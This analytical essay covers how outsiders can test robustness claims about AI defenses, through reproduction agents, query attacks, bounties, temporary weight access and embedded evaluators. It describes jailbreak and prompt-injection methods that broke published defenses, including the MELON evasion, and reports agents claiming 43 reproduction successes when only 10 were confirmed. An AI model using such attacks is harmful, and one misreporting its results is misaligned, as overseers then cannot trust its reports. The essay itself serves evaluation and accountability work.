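Agents have become very good at writing code from a paper's description. In the PaperBench benchmark, they replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers without the authors' code. In August 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, reported scores of 93.0 out of 100 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Qwen used a version of the test that grades the code itself, not whether running it reproduces the paper's results.

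Getting the right number is harder. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each, within a set tolerance. They sorted the papers by what the original authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code but no weights | 33 | 27% |
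| No code | 33 | 15% |

This is weaker evidence that weights matter than it seems, because the three groups contain different papers, and those with released weights may have been easier. For the agent that did best in the first two groups, the difference between 41% and 27% was not statistically significant, although its fall to 12% without any code was. The other three agents did about as well without weights as with them. The experiment therefore supports releasing code more clearly than releasing weights. It also left out the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so the best agents available would probably have scored higher.

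In many of the failures, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. This happened in 37 of the 132 attempts on papers with no released weights, compared with 24 of 136 when the weights were available. Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate the agents' mistakes from random variation and differences in hardware, because no human had reproduced the papers on the same machines. An outsider who retrains a defense and gets a lower figure also cannot tell which of these is the cause.

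Other failures came from carelessness. The most common, seen in 63 of the 400 attempts, was implementing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Unsuccessful agents stopped after using, on average, 29% of their computing budget. Successful agents tended to test each rebuilt component against a number from the paper before starting a compute-heavy run.

Even with released weights, the agent measured the wrong file in 18 attempts. For seven papers, a setting in a released configuration file or model description differed from the one in the paper. Authors who publish several checkpoints should state which one produced each result.

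The agents' own reports were unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successes, but the automated grader confirmed only 10. Unreliable reports are a bigger problem for rebuilt defenses than for released weights, because anyone can quickly check a claimed break of a published checkpoint. When an agent claims to have broken a rebuilt defense, somebody has to read the code and decide whether the copy was faithful.

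Cheap agents change the cost of rebuilding a defense. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, 78% of it for chip time, so the agent itself cost less than $3. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that rebuilding had taken five times as long as testing, but most of that time was expert labor. As the labor gets cheaper, the training run, which a released checkpoint would make unnecessary, accounts for more of the cost.

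Cheap rebuilding also makes it practical to train many copies of a defense and attack all of them. Let s be the share of faithful copies that would resist the attack. The chance that all n copies break is then

(1 − s)ⁿ

If 10 copies out of 10 break, the share that would survive, s, is probably below 26%, since a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. With 100 copies, as in Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian, the limit falls to about 3%. This is strong evidence against a method, but it applies to the model tested in the original paper only if that model came from the same recipe, which Sabre's developers denied in their case.

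## Proprietary language models and restricted outside testing

An outsider who lacks an image classifier's weights can often train another one for between a few dollars and a few thousand. Outsiders can't do that with a leading commercial language model, because its developer keeps the data and training recipe private and the training run costs far more than an outside tester could pay. If the company claims its model resists jailbreaks or prompt injections, outsiders have to test the system the company runs, on its terms.

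### The companies' case

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a model's weights. A competitor who had them could offer the same service without paying for the training.

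People who wanted to misuse the model could also remove its safeguards. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Companies often add separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, but these run on the company's servers, so anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

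The argument for withholding a commercial model's weights is better than the one for keeping Glaze closed. Secrecy was supposed to make Glaze harder to attack, whereas publishing the weights of a commercial model would let attackers skip the defense altogether.

The strength of the argument depends on whom the defense protects. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker and would remove the safeguards, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim and wants to keep them. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes an open-weight model, distributed by Meta, that ignores instructions hidden in the data it processes. The defense is a small set of added weights, and turning down one setting moves the model back towards its undefended version without any training. That would be a serious flaw in a jailbreak defense, but here users who did it would only expose themselves to prompt injection.

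Companies can also point out that their claims usually concern attackers who can only send queries, so generous query access should in principle be enough to test those claims.

### What outsiders lose

Critics answer that a company can change the model, the filters or the hidden instructions behind a public service at any time without renaming the product. Suppose an outsider's jailbreaks work 60% of the time in March and never in April. The company may have repaired the weakness or merely blocked those particular prompts. To find out, the outsider would want to develop new variants on the March system, which is no longer available. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's behavior on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

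Companies also withdraw old models entirely, including models used in four of the ICML papers that SAI tried to rerun. Either kind of change can be innocent. A company that froze its filters for researchers would leave its users exposed to attacks it already knew how to stop.

The other complaint is that a failed black-box attack proves little. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

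1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of finding a successful attack, while an attacker who makes 100,000 is almost certain to find one. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they should need fewer attempts. Automated attacks can easily make that many. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a widely used gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A company might well block an outsider who sent that many similar requests to its public service.

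*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because the outputs are direct evidence about the system being audited. It says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true of a successful attack on the day it happens, provided the testers used the same configuration as the public.

Outsiders have several substitutes for publication, and each supports different conclusions:

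| Substitute | If an attack succeeds | If every attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public API (an interface for sending queries) | The service was vulnerable on that date | Attackers with that budget and feedback found no way in |
| Bug bounty | The tested version was vulnerable, if the result becomes public | Nobody who took part met the company's definition of success |
| Temporary white-box access | The model is vulnerable, though perhaps only to someone with its weights | The model resisted stronger attacks, if readers trust the tester |
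| Resident evaluators | The model is vulnerable, and the evaluators may learn why | Informed people found no problem, on evidence that readers may not see |
| Open-weight model with the same defense | The method can fail, and anyone can confirm it | The method worked there, which says little about the company's model |

### How far queries alone can go

Query access gives attackers more power against language models than experience with image classifiers would suggest. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses with attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human ingenuity. They found gradient-based attacks unreliable, because text is made of separate tokens that an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. In their search attack, a language model proposes variations on a hostile text, the variations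 are scored by how close they came to working, and the process repeats from the best ones. Using search or reinforcement learning, neither of which needs the defense's weights, they fully or substantially broke all 12 defenses.

One of the 12 defenses tested was Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter. The search attack got past it more than 90% of the time when the filter guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can therefore refute a claim about a closed product, although this attack received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A company could make the search harder by withholding the score.

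Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box attacks. But they argue that white-box attacks are still useful because they find different failures, such as strings that look like gibberish and no human would think to try. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were strings of this kind, which researchers developed on an open model and then sent to the closed ones.

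Knowing how a defense works may help an attacker more than having its weights. MELON, another of the 12 defenses, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still takes the same actions, MELON treats them as the result of a hidden instruction. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the second run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the paper and the implementation, it quickly found an attack that behaved differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%. A company could give testers such a description without releasing any weights, and Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies do so when they employ human attackers.

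Queries are much less useful for working out why an attack failed. As Casper and colleagues point out, black-box testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. When a prompt gets a refusal, the tester often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter. This matters because the company may later loosen the filter or sell the same model to a business customer without it.

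### What a bounty can show

A bounty has the advantage of bringing in many people with different ideas. More than 500 people joined the online contest that Nasr and colleagues organized, and together they succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information about the target. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The comparison somewhat favors the humans because it counts any one person's success as a success for the whole group.

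Anthropic used a bounty to test Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of filters for prompts and answers. The company writes rules for which kinds of content are allowed and forbidden, and a language model uses them to generate training examples for the filters. According to Anthropic's February 2025 account, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to break a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

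This is decent evidence that a universal jailbreak of the prototype was hard to find, but weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, because an attack that drew out answers to half the questions would have counted as a failed attempt. The average participant spent about 16 hours, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public for about a week. This time 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four completed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The total effort was similar in the two tests, but the questions and participants had changed along with the filters, so the results can't show how much of the difference was due to the new version. They do show that a clean result from one bounty shouldn't be assumed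 to hold for the next version of the product.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the second result. A company that runs a bounty chooses the target, defines success and usually controls what becomes public, so readers seldom learn about programs that went badly. Some attackers may also keep a working jailbreak to themselves because it is worth more than the prize.

### Temporary access to the weights

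Casper and colleagues argue that testers should often get white-box access even to systems that the public can only query. Under "de facto white-box access", an auditor can run any procedure on the model, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, but can't copy the weights. They also describe "outside-the-box access", which covers code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

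The company could provide de facto white-box access through a special API. In one proposal, auditors receive a complete mock version of the model, develop their tests on it, and submit them to run on the real one. This resembles the arrangement in which outsiders attack a copy and send the attack to the authors, and both are weaker if the copy differs from the original in a way that matters.

An API can also reveal more about a model than its designers intend. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but that revealing certain products of weights and internal signals could let someone reconstruct the whole model. They call designing a secure and flexible API an open problem, and suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a company objects to a request.

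The simpler solution is to let auditors examine the weights on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts that penalize leaks. Casper and colleagues think that such safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about that posed by a company's own employees. This seems reasonable, since AI companies already trust many employees who may later join a competitor.

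White-box access lets testers attack a model's internal representations directly, as Schwinn and Geisler did with circuit breakers. A failed attack of this kind is better evidence of robustness than a failed text-only attack, because the attacker had more freedom. Testers who succeed this way still need to find a prompt with the same effect to show that someone who can only type text could also break the model.

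### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers mostly got early access to a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final release candidates. Only a test of the released version is direct evidence for a robustness claim. Training after an earlier checkpoint may have strengthened or weakened the defense, so a result from that checkpoint has the same problem as a result from a retrained copy.

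In the fall of 2026, two leading companies began letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions.

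OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as offering these evaluators model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

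Two of the assessors have published their terms in useful detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes further terms from Apollo's announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations | Four months for six people, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
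| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

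Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how this affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

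A more unusual limit is that Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm the information, Apollo may say so.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

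That is an honest way to handle the problem, and readers learn how much they are taking on trust. But a skeptic who thinks METR misread the evidence still can't examine it and argue back the way Carlini did with Sabre's code.

As announced, OpenAI's four pilots mainly test whether models misbehave of their own accord, for example by deceiving their developers, and whether the company would notice, rather than whether models resist jailbreaks or prompt injections. Companies could have robustness claims checked on the same terms, but one of those terms would cause a problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is normal practice in computer security and it protects users. But by the time the report appears, the version it describes may be gone, and other people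 can't check the attack or the fix unless the company keeps a copy.

A one-off assessment also goes out of date as the system changes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, co-authored by Stephen Casper, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reporting seems about the slowest useful pace for a service whose filters change from month to month.

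### An open model that carries the same defense

Researchers can avoid the access problem by applying a defense to a model that anyone may download. *Meta-SecAlign* gives this as a reason for its release, since the comparable industry defenses were "proprietary behind closed APIs". The release, which includes the code and two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, was meant to help researchers develop attacks and defenses together.

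On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent meets hostile instructions while carrying out tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against the larger model only 1.9% of the time. The models were released in July 2025. By October, Nasr and colleagues' search attack had succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. The paper's current revision acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection "is not solved". Release is meant to allow this kind of outside testing, which in this case took about three months.

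The paper also compares its model with commercial ones, which its authors could test only through their APIs:

| Attack | Meta-SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SEP (instruction following), fixed attacks | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| AlpacaFarm (instruction following), GCG attack using gradients | 47.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

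The figures are success rates for the attacker. *Meta-SecAlign* states that its results are not directly comparable with those of commercial systems, partly because those systems combine several undisclosed defenses. The last row is the most informative. The open model has the only bad result there because it is the only one of the three whose gradients outsiders could compute. Comparing the models by their worst known results would therefore penalize the developers who allowed the harder test.

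An attack that breaks the open model is a good reason to doubt a company's product that uses the same method, but it doesn't show that the product would fail at the same rate. In the paper, the GCG attack succeeded 20.7% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model and 47.1% of the time against the larger one, even though both were trained with the same recipe. A commercial model would differ in size, training data and filters.

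A defense's success on an open stand-in model transfers even less well to the company's product, since the company may have applied the method badly or combined it with something that weakens it. The stand-in is therefore most useful when the company publicly confirms that its product uses the same method, and then lets outsiders try the attacks that worked on the stand-in against the product.

Even with open weights, researchers may be unable to explain a result. The defense raised the larger model's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 59.8% to 84.5%, which is odd for a security measure. The authors traced the gain to two failures that no longer occurred, but they couldn't explain why, because Meta hasn't disclosed how it trained the underlying Llama model. They published the logs so that others could investigate.

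### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company can't find a suitable evaluator.

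After release, they agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, including the models' written reasoning, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Access to the less protected versions is valuable for testing defenses, because evaluators can run the same attack with and without the safeguards to see how much protection they add.

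The code lets companies provide this access through an API, visits to their premises or downloadable weights, so a company can comply without publishing anything. The code is more specific about who gets access than about what they can do with it. A company that offered only an API might therefore comply even if evaluators could not run a gradient-based attack.

### A minimum record for a private model

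Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. For a claim about a private model, a useful record would include at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it was an early checkpoint or the released one
- everything around the model, including filters and their thresholds, hidden instructions, tools and sampling settings
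- what the attackers knew about the defense, and what feedback they received
- the attack budget in people, hours and queries, with the number of tries allowed per request
- who judged whether an attack had succeeded, and how
- complete logs, including the failed attempts
- any access the company refused and any evidence it redacted
- how long the company will keep the tested version available

Most items on this list require little of the company and reveal nothing about the weights. Transluce has already promised to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard for evaluators. The method of judging belongs on the list because automated judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

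The test logs are harder to release because a working jailbreak may contain instructions that nobody should publish. The evaluator could keep the full logs and release only the harmless parts. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the contents. If the company published hashes of its weights and filter settings, a tester who returned a year later could confirm that the model on offer was the one in the original report.

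Logs and hashes only let people verify what happened in the original test. Someone who invents a better attack needs the old system to find out whether the robustness claim was true. Storing the model is cheap, since 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 140 gigabytes, and even a much larger model would fit on a few disks. Running it is expensive, but the company would only need to load it when a tester had a new attack to try. The company would also have to preserve the filters and surrounding software, which is probably harder.

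A company that retires a model version because it was unsafe can still let vetted testers use it on the company's own machines, without offering it to the public. The company should commit to this access for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and announce the commitment before the test, when it doesn't yet know whether the result will be embarrassing.
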